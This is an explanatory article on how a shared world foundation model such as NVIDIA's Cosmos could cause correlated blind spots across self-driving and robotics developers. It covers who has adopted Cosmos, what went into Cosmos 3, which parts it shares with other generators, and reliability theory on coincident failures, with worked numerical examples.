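# Common-mode failures when many developers train on the same world foundation model

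## What it means for many developers to share one world model

A world foundation model is a large model, trained mostly on video, that generates or predicts physical scenes and that developers can adapt to many uses. Companies that build self-driving vehicles and robots use these models to generate training video, especially of situations that their own cameras rarely record. The chipmaker NVIDIA openly releases one family of these models, called Cosmos, so many companies can use the same one. If that model has a gap in what it can depict, products from unrelated companies could all fail in the same situation for the same reason. No published study has measured whether or how often this happens.

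A world foundation model predicts what comes next in a video, given the video so far and an input that changes the scene, such as a robot's action or a written description. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which introduced NVIDIA's Cosmos, defines the term this way. The word "foundation" refers to breadth. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts these models with older world models, which researchers often trained for a single environment or task. A developer can adapt the released model to a particular car or robot by post-training it, which means training it further on the developer's own recordings. The released model has already learned in general how objects look and move, so this dataset can be much smaller than the original one.

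### Filling gaps with generated video

Most driving video is uneventful. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a primary reason for using world models in autonomous driving is that safety-critical edge cases, such as near misses, odd road layouts and unusual weather, are scarce. NVIDIA (2026) makes the same case to customers, describing rare and difficult footage as costly and slow to capture, and offers ready-made workflows for driving scenarios, changes of weather and rare events. A world foundation model used this way is a generator, and its output is synthetic data. A downstream model is the perception or control model that a company trains partly on that data and then installs in a vehicle or robot.

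Training on generated video can work. Recordings of robots failing are hard to collect, so *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) generates videos of failures to help train a detector that notices when a robot's task has gone wrong. It fine-tunes a Cosmos model on real successes and failures, transfers the motion from recorded failures into scenes where the robot had succeeded, and filters the resulting videos. In a preliminary comparison, a detector trained on real data alone found 28 of 36 failure intervals, and one trained with the generated videos added found 33. The gain came from putting recorded failures into new surroundings, so the comparison doesn't show what happens with a failure nobody has recorded.

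Suppose a popular generator almost never generates scenes of an overturned lorry across the lanes of a motorway. Three companies, A, B and C, each write their own driving software, have almost no footage of such a scene, and use this generator to fill the gaps in their data.

Trucks do overturn on real roads. *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2020*, the yearly statistics from the US truck-safety agency FMCSA, counts about 415,000 police-reported crashes involving large trucks. Overturning was the first harmful event in 4% of the fatal crashes and 2% of the others, or roughly 8,000 crashes, though the figures do not show how many of those trucks blocked the road. In June 2020, a Tesla in Taiwan drove into an overturned truck that was lying on its side across two lanes, according to a press account collected in the AI Incident Database. The driver said that the car's Autopilot was on, according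 to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020).

The generator's weakness is the hypothetical part of this example. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a recent generation of the models, does acknowledge that real driving video contains too much ordinary cruising. To correct for this, NVIDIA added 264,000 simulated clips in seven categories, ranging from cut-ins (about a third of the clips) to emergency vehicles (under 3%). None of the seven is devoted to overturned lorries, but that isn't evidence that Cosmos generates them badly, because most of its training video comes from elsewhere.

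### Three ways to get a scene out of a generator

How much the missing lorry affects A, B and C depends on how they use the generator. In every video mode of *Cosmos 3*, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a scene remains. The modes differ in what the developer supplies to guide this process.

The generator has the most freedom when it is given only text. Company A asks for a thousand clips of "hazards on a motorway", and the generator's own tendencies determine which hazards appear. The clips show debris, stopped cars and sudden braking, but almost no overturned lorries. Company A could ask for overturned lorries specifically, but someone there would have to think of them, and then notice if the generator produced upright ones instead.

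Company B gives the generator the opening of a recorded clip to continue. The opening fixes the road, the traffic and the light at the start, but not what happens next. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, its prediction model Cosmos Predict 2.5 can generate such sequences up to 30 seconds long. If B's clip shows a lorry swaying in a crosswind, a generator with this gap will tend to show it driving on. If the lorry is already lying in the road when the clip starts, the generator has less to generate for itself.

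In re-rendering, by contrast, Company C takes a scene it has recorded or simulated and has the generator redraw it at night or in the rain. NVIDIA publishes step-by-step recipes for doing this to driving footage, and *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) explains the method. Software first reduces the input to one or more control videos, showing the outlines of objects, their distance from the camera, or coloured masks that separate them. Each kind of control has its own branch of the network, and a map of weights sets how strongly each branch counts at each place and moment in the video. A developer can therefore hold a foreground object tightly to its original shape and let the background vary. Driving scenes can also use controls built from lidar scans and from detailed road maps with boxes around the vehicles.

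So if C's input contains an overturned lorry, its output usually will too, and it matters much less that the generator rarely invents such scenes on its own. It can still matter a little, because the colours in the mask control only tell objects apart. The generator has to infer what each object is from its shape and the written prompt, and it could render a long box on its side as a wall. C also depends on the generator for the very changes it asked for. If the generator gets the look of headlights on a wet road wrong, that error reaches C in full, whatever objects C put into the scene.

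Saying that three companies "use the same generator" leaves out what each one uses it for. Company A lets the generator choose the scenes, while Company C lets it determine only their appearance.

### Blind spots and common-mode failures

A blind spot is a class of real situations in which a model fails far more often than it does on average. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, add that the cases should share one concept that a person can understand, such as "overturned lorries". This requirement excludes a random set of misread images.

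Reliability engineering has terms for several systems failing together, but their definitions vary. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, defines common-cause failures as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. It defines common-mode failures as failures of different items in the same manner, possibly from different causes. The nuclear industry's definition in the IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, under *common mode failure* (2014), requires both the same manner and a single cause. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, concluded that no standard definition exists. The nuclear definition comes closest to fitting companies that share a world model, for which a common-mode failure is the failure of several systems in the same situation for a shared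 reason.

Software researchers use the term in much this way. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies it to AI agents that write both a program and its tests. If the agent misreads the specification, the program can pass the tests even though both are wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not inherit the misreading, and if both agents are built on the same underlying model, their errors may remain partly correlated even when they exchange nothing. Companies A, B and C are in a similar position because they use the same world model, even though they never communicate.

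The co-failure rate is the share of test inputs on which all the systems fail. Excess co-failure is that rate divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently, so a value of 1 means no excess. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced this ratio in *Picking on the Same Person* to study people whom every employer's screening software rejects. They divide by the expected rate because inaccurate systems often fail together by chance, and the raw rate cannot separate that from a real tendency to fail on the same cases.

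Suppose each of the three companies' models fails on 1% of a million test scenes. If the failures were independent, all three models would fail on the same scene about once (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000). Now suppose that 100 of the scenes contain an overturned lorry, that all three models fail on every one of those, and that their other failures are independent. The models then fail together on about 101 scenes, so the excess co-failure ratio is about 100. But the lorry scenes account for only 100 of each company's 10,000 failures, and fixing them all would raise its score from 99% to just 99.01%. Each company therefore has little reason to notice this blind spot, even though it causes nearly all of the joint failures.

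### Shared software, shared parts, shared data

Three situations get mixed up in discussions of this risk, and they differ a great deal in strength.

A company's cars normally all run the same software. If A's software misses overturned lorries, every car in A's fleet misses them. This is serious, but it can happen without a shared generator, and we can't infer anything from it about B's or C's cars.

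Several companies can also build the same component into their vehicles. According to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Data Factory*, carmakers and robotaxi firms are bringing fleets to market on DRIVE Hyperion, the company's platform for driverless vehicles. NVIDIA also offers developers an open driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which it presents in *Model Development for Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles*. Such a component runs while the car drives, so a fault in it can directly affect the cars of every company that uses it.

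A generator used only for training data does not run in the car, so its faults can affect the car only through the model a company trains on the generated clips. The company chooses which clips to request, checks them, mixes them with recorded footage and trains a model that may be very different from a competitor's. Each step can dilute or remove a fault.

Economists and computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues extended the term to systems that only share components, and they treat shared training data and a shared underlying model as separate cases to test. The two cases are easy to confuse with Cosmos, because the uses proposed in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* include both generating data and serving as the starting point for the model that controls the machine. A company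 that builds its control model this way has a model derived from Cosmos in its product. If its cars failed alongside a competitor's, the cause might be the inherited model or the training clips, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

### Five conditions

For the worry about a common source of training data to be justified, all of the following must hold.

1. Many developers use the same generator for a material share of their data.
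2. The generator has stable defects or omissions, which recur for every user and do not vary at random from clip to clip.
3. These defects survive each developer's own data, filtering and training.
4. The resulting errors coincide more than they would have anyway.
5. The coincidence matters for safety.

The third condition is harder to assess than it looks because an omission is harder to detect than a visible defect. If the generator draws lorries with melted wheels, a company can throw the clips out. GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces open physical AI data factory blueprint for robots and more* reports that NVIDIA's Cosmos Evaluator, which runs on another Cosmos model, scores and filters generated data automatically. Companies could therefore end up sharing a filter as well as a generator. But a filter that judges clips one at a time cannot detect that a scene is missing. Footage from outside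 the generator would help, and B may have some, or may have post-trained its copy of the generator on recordings that include a motorway pile-up.

The lorry example is weakest on the fourth condition. A, B and C turned to the generator because they lacked footage of rare events. Without it, all three might still have missed the overturned lorry, as the Tesla in Taiwan did with no generated video known to be involved. Some scenes are hard for everybody, so even companies with nothing in common can show excess co-failure above 1. The relevant comparison is with the same companies filling their gaps separately, using different generators, test tracks or hand-built simulations. Sharing makes matters worse if at least one of those separate efforts would have covered the lorry, if the generator gives all three companies false confidence that the gap is closed, or if their systems learn something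 wrong from it, for instance because it always shows overturned lorries with their wheels towards the camera.

Engineers first worried about common-cause failures in systems where one part backs up another, and the IEC notes that such failures reduce the value of redundancy. Cars from rival companies do not normally back each other up. If a shared blind spot causes cars from companies A, B and C to hit overturned lorries in different cities in different months, the total harm is no greater than if each company had a different blind spot that was equally frequent and dangerous. Sharing a blind spot matters when cars from several makers reach the same blocked motorway, or when somebody treats B's good record as independent evidence that C's cars are safe.

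Nobody has tested all five conditions together, so judging a piece of evidence means asking which of them it addresses. For example, a list of companies that have adopted Cosmos supports part of the first condition but provides no evidence about the other four.

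## Who uses Cosmos, and what other generators share with it

NVIDIA has linked more than fifty companies to Cosmos since it launched the first models in January 2025. Most of the public evidence on who uses Cosmos comes from NVIDIA's own announcements, which range from statements that a company uses it to statements that a company plans to join a consortium.

At the launch, NVIDIA listed fifteen companies as early adopters, and two months later NVIDIA (2025) described what several of them were doing. NVIDIA (2026) added robot makers in March 2026, when it announced Cosmos 3. NVIDIA (2026) added the carmaker Li Auto and several electronics groups when it released the model in June, and NVIDIA (2026) named Japanese manufacturers in July. In November, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, named companies that are trying out GR00T 2, a robot control model built on Cosmos.

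| Announcement | Companies | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, January 2025 | Fifteen, including Waabi, XPENG and Uber in driving | "among the first to adopt" Cosmos |
| NVIDIA, March 2025 | 1X, Nexar, Oxa | "using" Cosmos Predict |
| NVIDIA, March 2025 | Agility Robotics | "will be an early adopter" of Cosmos Transfer |
| NVIDIA, March 2026 | FieldAI, Skild AI | using Cosmos "for data generation" |
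| NVIDIA, March 2026 | Generalist AI | using Cosmos "to explore generating synthetic data" |
| NVIDIA, March 2026 | Ten humanoid makers, including Boston Dynamics, Figure and AGIBOT | using Cosmos, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab |
| NVIDIA, June 2026 | Li Auto in driving; Samsung, LG Electronics, Doosan Robotics and others in robotics | "building on the Cosmos platform" |
| NVIDIA, July 2026 | 22 Japanese organisations, including Honda R&D, TIER IV and Turing | "intend to join" the Cosmos Coalition |
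| NVIDIA, July 2026 | Mujin, Kubota, Telexistence | "exploring" Cosmos |
| Docca, November 2026 | Foxconn, Nexuni, Siemens | "applying", "testing" and "evaluating" GR00T 2 |

Only some of these entries concern training data. Foxconn, Nexuni and Siemens are trying out a control model derived from Cosmos, which could carry a Cosmos fault into their robots even if they never generated a clip with Cosmos themselves. NVIDIA promoted the same model again on 1 December 2026, along with Alpamayo 2 Edge, a driving model for farm, construction, mining and logistics vehicles. The ten humanoid makers use Cosmos alongside two conventional simulation tools, and NVIDIA does not say how much any one maker relies on each of the three.

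Skild AI, which develops control software for many kinds of robot, is the clearest case. NVIDIA has named it in four announcements and has twice stated that it uses Cosmos to produce or augment training data. Skild AI is working with ABB Robotics and Universal Robots to put its software into their machines. A fault in Skild AI's model could therefore reach customers of both manufacturers, whose robots would share that model as well as Cosmos.

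The evidence is thinner for driving. In its March 2025 release, NVIDIA listed Uber among the first to adopt Cosmos for richer training data. The only detail is in a later passage about tools for sorting video, where NVIDIA wrote that Uber and Waabi are "advancing autonomous vehicles development", which is too vague to show what either company was doing. Li Auto is the only driving company on the June 2026 list, and TIER IV and Turing, two Japanese developers of self-driving software, had so far said only that they intended to use Cosmos.

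The lists may also omit some users. Foretellix and Parallel Domain, which supply simulation tools to autonomous-driving developers, work with an NVIDIA blueprint that uses Cosmos Transfer to vary weather, lighting and sensor data. Their customers could train on Cosmos output without being named in an announcement.

### What the announcements leave out

The first condition is that many developers use the same generator for a material share of their data. In its four press releases from March 2025 to July 2026, NVIDIA never states what share of any company's training data is generated. A company counts as "using" Cosmos whether it adds a thousand generated clips to ten million recorded ones or generates half its training set. NVIDIA also rarely says whether a company generates scenes from text, continues recorded clips or re-renders them, although this choice largely determines which of the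 generator's faults can reach the product.

It is also often unclear which Cosmos model a company uses. According to its model card, *Cosmos 3* was published by NVIDIA on 31 May 2026, so companies that adopted Cosmos in 2025 began with earlier models. Some may have upgraded since, and others may have kept a version they had already post-trained, so two companies on the lists may never have used the same model.

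The announcements also don't list companies that tried Cosmos and gave it up. A company's absence from a release doesn't show whether it uses Cosmos, because NVIDIA chose which companies to promote each month. In the legal notice at the end of its March 2025 release, NVIDIA classes statements about third parties adopting its products as forward-looking, meaning that adoption may turn out differently.

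The evidence that many developers use Cosmos is fairly good for robotics and modest for driving. There is no evidence on the material share.

### Developers with their own generators

Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, introduced its own generator, the Waymo World Model, in February (Waymo, 2026). It built the model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, another Alphabet company. In one demonstration, the simulation follows a real event in which a vehicle drives the wrong way, then switches to generated camera and lidar images. Company B in the lorry example similarly uses a recorded opening and a generated continuation.

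Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses Genie 3 to train on edge cases. Others want Cosmos for the same reason. Waymo's scenes range from tornadoes to encounters with elephants, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Google has since announced a successor, Genie 4, but *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes it as a research preview for selected testers. Carmakers cannot download it as they can Cosmos.

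Wayve, a British developer of driving software, has published its own GAIA series of driving world models since 2023. In October 2025, Tesla described a neural simulator trained on video from its own cars. Both accounts predate 2026, so they are weaker evidence of what either company does now.

If these companies do rely on their own generators, a gap in Cosmos would not reach their cars through training clips, and much of today's driverless traffic would not share that risk. But the companies that do use Cosmos may be more exposed than average. A company with a large fleet has enough footage to train its own generator or correct a borrowed one. A company that turns to Cosmos because it has little footage is short of the data that would reveal a gap.

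An in-house generator isn't necessarily fully independent either. Waymo credits Genie 3's world knowledge to training on a very large and varied set of videos, and Cosmos 3 was also trained mostly on general video.

### What went into Cosmos 3

*Cosmos 3* reports that NVIDIA cut and filtered 3 billion source videos down to 347.7 million clips for the first stage of training. The model card lists 340 million samples of YouTube video. If both figures count the same kind of clip, YouTube supplied about 98% of them. The generator's broad knowledge of the world would then come largely from what people choose to film and upload. Any other generator trained mainly on YouTube would have the same bias. Genie 3 could be one of them, since Google owns YouTube.

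The second stage concentrated on harder and more specialised material. Clips of robots, driving and human activity made up 43.9% of the video in this stage, and clips chosen for known difficulties, such as fast or complex motion, made up another 10.1%. NVIDIA also began to pair video with records of the movements that produced it, so that the model could learn what a steering manoeuvre or a hand movement does to the scene. This part of the data contains 61,300 hours:

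- First-person recordings of people using their hands account for 41,300 hours.
- Driving logs account for 10,000 hours. NVIDIA recorded them with its Hyperion vehicle platform and selected them for varied weather, light, roads and manoeuvres.
- Robot recordings account for 5,400 hours. About four fifths of those hours come from a single manufacturer, AgiBot.
- Footage with estimated camera movements accounts for the remaining 4,600 hours.

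These proportions suggest where to look for stable omissions. Robots built very differently from AgiBot's have fewer close matches in the data. Several manufacturers are also building fleets of driverless cars on Hyperion, so the cameras that recorded the logs may resemble those on the finished cars. That should help those manufacturers and may help others less.

The generator learns to follow a map of the scene from a separate driving dataset, MADS. It contains 1.1 million samples, each filmed by seven synchronised cameras, from 14 geographic regions that include the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The generator depends on its other training footage for kinds of road found only outside those regions. The maps mark lane lines, road boundaries and traffic lights, and put boxes around vehicles and pedestrians. NVIDIA's description has no category for a fallen load or an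 animal. If companies re-rendered scenes from such maps without specifying these objects some other way, for instance in the written prompt, the generator would probably leave the same objects out for all of them.

Cosmos 3 was also trained on generated material. Synthetic images made up 36% of the image mixture in the second stage, and the model card attributes 29 million images to two other generators, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 and HiDream-I1. Besides the simulated driving clips, NVIDIA added simulated scenes of robots, warehouses, people and physical interactions. To teach Cosmos 3 to recognise collisions, NVIDIA took clips from the driving simulator CARLA, altered them with an older Cosmos model, Cosmos-Transfer2.5, and derived 3,400 labelled questions from them. These questions are a tiny part of the training data, but faults in one generation of Cosmos can pass to the next this way.

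Some Cosmos users also supply its training data. The dashcam company Nexar used Cosmos Predict in 2025, and the model card for Cosmos 3 lists 600,000 samples from Nexar. A developer's own recordings are normally the best check on a generator built by someone else, but they are a weaker check if the generator was trained on them, because situations missing from the recordings may also be missing from the generated clips.

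### Parts shared with other generators

Cosmos 3 is an American model that uses a good deal of Alibaba's technology. Its video encoder comes from Wan 2.2, Alibaba's openly released family of video generators. Its two main versions, Nano and Super, start from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images and video. Qwen3-VL also generated the captions for the training data. So a company that uses Wan and a company that uses Cosmos can have generators from different makers that share parts.

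The video encoder is the most direct route for a shared defect. Raw video is too large for a generator to process pixel by pixel, so an encoder first compresses it. The generator works on the compressed version, and a matching decoder turns the result back into pixels. In Cosmos 3, each compressed unit represents a 32-by-32-pixel square across four frames, or about a sixth of a second at 24 frames per second. Each unit holds many numbers, so the detail inside the square isn't necessarily lost. But if the encoder discards something, such as a thin cable hanging over the road or the flicker of a distant hazard light, later training can't fully restore it.

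NVIDIA took the encoder from the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 and kept it frozen during training, so any weakness it had in Wan is still there in Cosmos 3. This matters even to Company C, which re-renders its own recordings and so depends least on what the generator has learned about events on roads. Cosmos passes C's control video through this encoder before redrawing the scene, so C can get the encoder's errors even when it supplies the overturned lorry itself.

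The captions are a less obvious source of shared failures. NVIDIA fine-tuned two Qwen3-VL models to describe its training images and clips, and the model card counts 1,115 million captions, which equals the number of images and clips combined. The generator learned from these captions which words go with which scenes. If the captioning models tended to describe overturned lorries as parked trailers, every developer who typed "overturned lorry" would have trouble generating one, even though the footage was in the training data. NVIDIA tried to limit such errors. It found that free-form captions often left out details of complex scenes, so it switched to a fixed form with fields for objects, positions and actions, and measured a large improvement in how much the captions covered.

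The starting weights are probably the weakest of these routes. NVIDIA built Cosmos 3 with two connected networks: a Reasoner, which interprets video and produces text, and a Generator, which produces video. It started the Reasoner from Qwen3-VL, trained it on about 24 million more examples, and then used its weights to start the Generator. Training continued on hundreds of millions of images and clips. That much training could correct a misconception inherited from Qwen3-VL, although there would be fewer examples to correct one about rare scenes. NVIDIA started the smallest version, Edge, from its own language model instead. Two companies that use different sizes of Cosmos 3 may therefore share less than the common name suggests.

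Sharing a part does not prove that generators share a defect. Overall benchmark scores can't show whether they do, either. In NVIDIA's comparison of text-to-video models, Cosmos3-Super scores 80.0 and Wan2.2-A14B, another member of the Wan 2.2 family, scores 78.0, but models with similar totals may fail on the same prompts or on different ones. Finding out would require comparing their failures prompt by prompt.

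### Shared prompts, filters and datasets

Developers can also end up with similar training data because they follow the same instructions. NVIDIA recommends expanding every text prompt into a long structured description before generating a video, and publishes templates for doing so. Developers can do this with the Cosmos Reasoner or an outside language model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which NVIDIA uses in an example on the model card.

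If Company A asks only for "hazards on a motorway", the language model supplies the specific hazard, along with the vehicles, the light and the camera angle. An explicit request for an overturned lorry should survive, because the template includes an instruction to preserve the subjects, actions and setting the user described. If A's competitors type something equally vague and use the same language model, they may all get the same few kinds of hazard. The language model's additions are the easiest shared element to change, since a company can write its own descriptions or its own list of hazards.

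Filters are harder to separate from the generator. In March 2025 NVIDIA suggested using Cosmos Reason, the family's model for interpreting video, to label and select training data, though it named no company doing this. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA trained the Reasoner to judge whether generated video is physically plausible, partly on 13,500 human answers to questions about 1,000 generated clips. It then initialized the Generator with the Reasoner's weights. NVIDIA trained both on driving data from MADS. A company that generates clips with Cosmos 3 and checks them with the same model's Reasoner may therefore miss some of the generator's mistakes.

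The datasets can reach developers who don't use the model. NVIDIA has released all five of the simulated collections it made for Cosmos 3, including the one for driving. A company that built its own generator from scratch could download the driving collection to cover rare events, and would then have the same simulated scenarios as Cosmos, with the same omissions.

NVIDIA now also offers simulators from the same family that generate the next moment of a scene in response to what the car or robot has just done (Joshi, 2026, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*). According to a Korean-language summary on a PyTorch forum, *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026), there are four, two for driving and two for robots, all derived from Cosmos3-Nano. According to the same summary, the faster driving simulator produces worse images than the model it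 came from, and NVIDIA calls in its technical report for separate validation before anyone relies on these models to train or evaluate control software.

Such a simulator could hide a blind spot that began in the training data. If Company A trains its software on Cosmos clips with no overturned lorries, then tests it in a simulator that never produces one, the test won't show whether the software can handle one. Recorded footage or a hand-built test scene would give the company a better chance of finding the problem.

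### The Cosmos Coalition

A developer worried about relying on Cosmos might buy clips from a second supplier, but some of the obvious candidates now work with NVIDIA. The Cosmos Coalition, which NVIDIA launched with Cosmos 3, includes Runway, LTX and Black Forest Labs, which build their own image or video generators. The other founders are the robotics developers Agile Robots, Generalist and Skild AI. Members can contribute models, research and evaluation methods, and can use Cosmos 3, its training tools and NVIDIA's cloud computers.

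This could either reduce common defects or spread them. With more organisations examining the same open model, somebody is more likely to notice a defect, such as an inability to draw an overturned lorry, and a single repair could then help everyone who updates. But if members adopt one another's components, or tune their generators to the same tests, their products will tend to have the same gaps in whatever those tests don't cover. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't specify which parts, if any, Runway or the others will take from Cosmos. A company that buys from one of them as a safeguard would need to ask about the encoder, the captions and the training data, because a different supplier may not be an independent source.

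## What reliability theory says about shared causes of failure

Even companies with completely separate suppliers would not fail independently, for a reason engineers worked out in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the versions' outputs. The plan depended on different versions failing on different inputs. The NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that keeping the teams apart does not guarantee this, because some inputs are harder than others for every team.

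### Why separate development is not enough

Their model rests on one function, θ(x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen program, written independently to the same specification, fails in situation x. For driving software, θ might be close to zero on an empty motorway in daylight and much higher for an overturned lorry in fog.

Suppose two teams have no contact at all. In a given situation x, one program's failure tells us nothing about the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). But nobody knows in advance which situation will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² across all situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance:

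P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right, the average failure rate squared, is the value expected if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between situations. It is zero only if every situation that can occur is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Two coins can both land on tails more often than independent coins would, even if neither affects the other, when the same conditions change the odds for both. For example, each coin might land on tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another, with the two sets equally likely. Each coin then lands on tails half the time overall. Two independent coins would both land on tails 25% of the time, but these two do so 26% of the time (the average of 0.4² = 16% and 0.6² = 36%).

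The gap between the actual rate of joint failure and the rate independence predicts is far larger in relative terms when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small invented example in which a random program fails 0.58% of the time. Two such programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence predicts. They also explain that seeing one program fail raises the chance that the second fails in the same situation from p, the average failure rate, to p + Var(θ)/p, because the first failure is evidence that the situation is a hard one.

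This can happen even when the hardest situations defeat only a minority of programs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and only one in ten fails on the worst inputs. Two programs from that population would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A designer who wanted a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs would need 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to make up these distributions because nobody had measured θ for real programs. But Knight and Leveson soon found by experiment that separately written programs fail together too often for their failures to be independent.

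The theory therefore predicts an excess co-failure above 1 even if companies A, B and C have nothing in common except the roads.

### What a shared generator adds

Eckhardt and Lee treated all the teams as working in the same way. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and its own average failure rate, p_A or p_B:

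P(A and B both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if A is strong where B is weak, and the two then fail together less often than independent systems would. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, but they expected programs developed by different methods to fail together less often than programs developed by a single method, provided the individual programs are equally reliable.

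A company's choice of generator is part of its method. If A and B both train on clips from a generator that almost never depicts overturned lorries, θ_A and θ_B can rise in the same situations. A simplified version of the model shows what the size of this effect depends on. Let d(x) be the difficulty that a situation would have for either company with any training data, and let g(x) be the extra difficulty caused by gaps in the generator. The factors s_A and s_B stand for how much of that extra difficulty survives each company's own footage, filtering and training:

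θ_A = d + s_A · g and θ_B = d + s_B · g

If the generator's gaps are unrelated to the general difficulty of situations, then

Cov(θ_A, θ_B) = Var(d) + s_A · s_B · Var(g)

Var(d) is present whichever generator the companies use. The generator's contribution depends on the product of the two factors, so it shrinks quickly when both fall. If each company's own data removes two thirds of the generator's effect, the contribution falls to a ninth of its original size. If B does not use the generator, the contribution is zero, however much A relies on it.

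Using two different generators may not remove this contribution either. The covariance between the two generators' gaps then replaces Var(g), and it could still be large if both models learned mostly from YouTube or share a video encoder. In practice, the gaps are probably also related to general difficulty, because situations that people rarely film are rare in everybody's data. This raises the covariance further and makes it harder to tell how much of it the generator caused.

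Littlewood and Miller also asked how best to spread a few methods over many versions. According to Littlewood and colleagues, they found that if five versions can use three equally good methods, the chance that all five fail is lower when the versions are split two, two and one than when they are split three, one and one. For generators, this favours a market with several comparable suppliers over one with a dominant supplier and a few small ones. The suppliers have to be comparable because a company that avoids Cosmos for variety and picks a much worse generator could increase joint failures as well as its own.

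### A worked example

Suppose that a blind spot covers 0.1% of the situations that cars meet. Each company's system fails half the time inside the blind spot and 0.05% of the time outside it. Within each of these two groups of situations, the systems fail independently of one another.

The average failure rate of each system is about 0.1%, and half of its failures come from the blind spot:

0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.001

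The co-failure rate for two systems is about 0.025%:

0.001 × 0.5² + 0.999 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.00025

If the failures were independent, the probability that both systems fail would be 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.0001%, so the excess co-failure is about 250. The correlation ρ between the two systems' failures, Var(θ) divided by p(1−p), is about 0.25.

With five companies, all five systems fail in about 3 situations per 100,000. The table compares this case with five systems that have the same average failure rate but fail independently.

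| Systems that fail in the same situation | Situations per 100,000, shared blind spot | Situations per 100,000, independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 265 | 498 |
| Exactly two | 32 | 1 |
| Exactly three | 31 | Almost none |
| Exactly four | 16 | Almost none |
| All five | 3 | Almost none |
| Total failures, counting every system | 500 | 500 |

The expected total is the same in both columns because it depends only on the number of systems, N, and their average failure rate, p. The blind spot changes how the failures cluster. For the number of systems that fail in a single situation,

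Var = N · p(1−p) · [1 + (N−1)ρ]

If each system fails with probability p, it contributes p(1−p) to the variance of the number of failures, and the correlations between pairs supply the rest. With five systems and a correlation of 0.25 between each pair, the variance is twice what it would be if failures were independent. With fifty systems and the same correlation, it is about 13 times as large.

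Clustering also helps engineers by leaving them fewer separate problems to find. At least one system fails in about 346 situations per 100,000, compared with 499 if the failures were independent. A single repair to the blind spot would remove half of all the failures if it reached every company.

Most of the joint failures disappear if A's and B's blind spots are the same size but in different places. The two systems then fail together slightly less often than independence predicts, so their failures have negative covariance. If half of A's blind spot would instead overlap with B's even with different generators, the excess co-failure would already be about 126. Moving both companies to the same generator would raise it to 250 at most, and only that increase would result from sharing.

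The companies' own data also makes a large difference. If their recordings cut each system's failure rate inside the blind spot from 50% to 10%, joint failures of two systems fall about 24-fold, from 25 per 100,000 situations to about 1.

Testing can have the opposite effect on the ratio. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. Suppose A and B use ordinary road tests to eliminate every failure outside the blind spot, but none inside it. Each company's failure rate halves, to 0.05%. The co-failure rate stays at 0.025%, and the excess co-failure rises from 250 to 1,000. The cars are safer, and the ratio has risen only because fewer joint failures would now be expected under independence. Comparing two generations of driving software therefore requires the co-failure rate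 as well as the ratio.

### When the failures would actually cluster

All of these figures assume that the systems face the same situation. This is realistic for a nuclear reactor with two protection programs, Littlewood and colleagues' example, because both programs monitor the same plant. But cars from rival companies usually encounter overturned lorries at different places and times, so their crashes cluster only if something exposes many cars to the blind spot at once, such as an ice storm across a region where all the companies operate.

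Sharing a generator also concentrates risk even if the cars never meet the same lorry, because nobody knows in advance which generators have a serious gap. Suppose each generator has a 10% chance of a gap that causes ten extra crashes a year at every company using it. If five companies use five unrelated generators, there is a 41% chance that at least one company has extra crashes, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. If they share one generator, there is a 10% chance of fifty extra crashes a year and a 90% chance of none. The expected number of extra crashes is five a year either way. Sharing makes extra crashes less likely, but there are more of them when they do happen. Whether that is worse depends on how much harder fifty crashes would be to deal with than ten.

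### The beta-factor method

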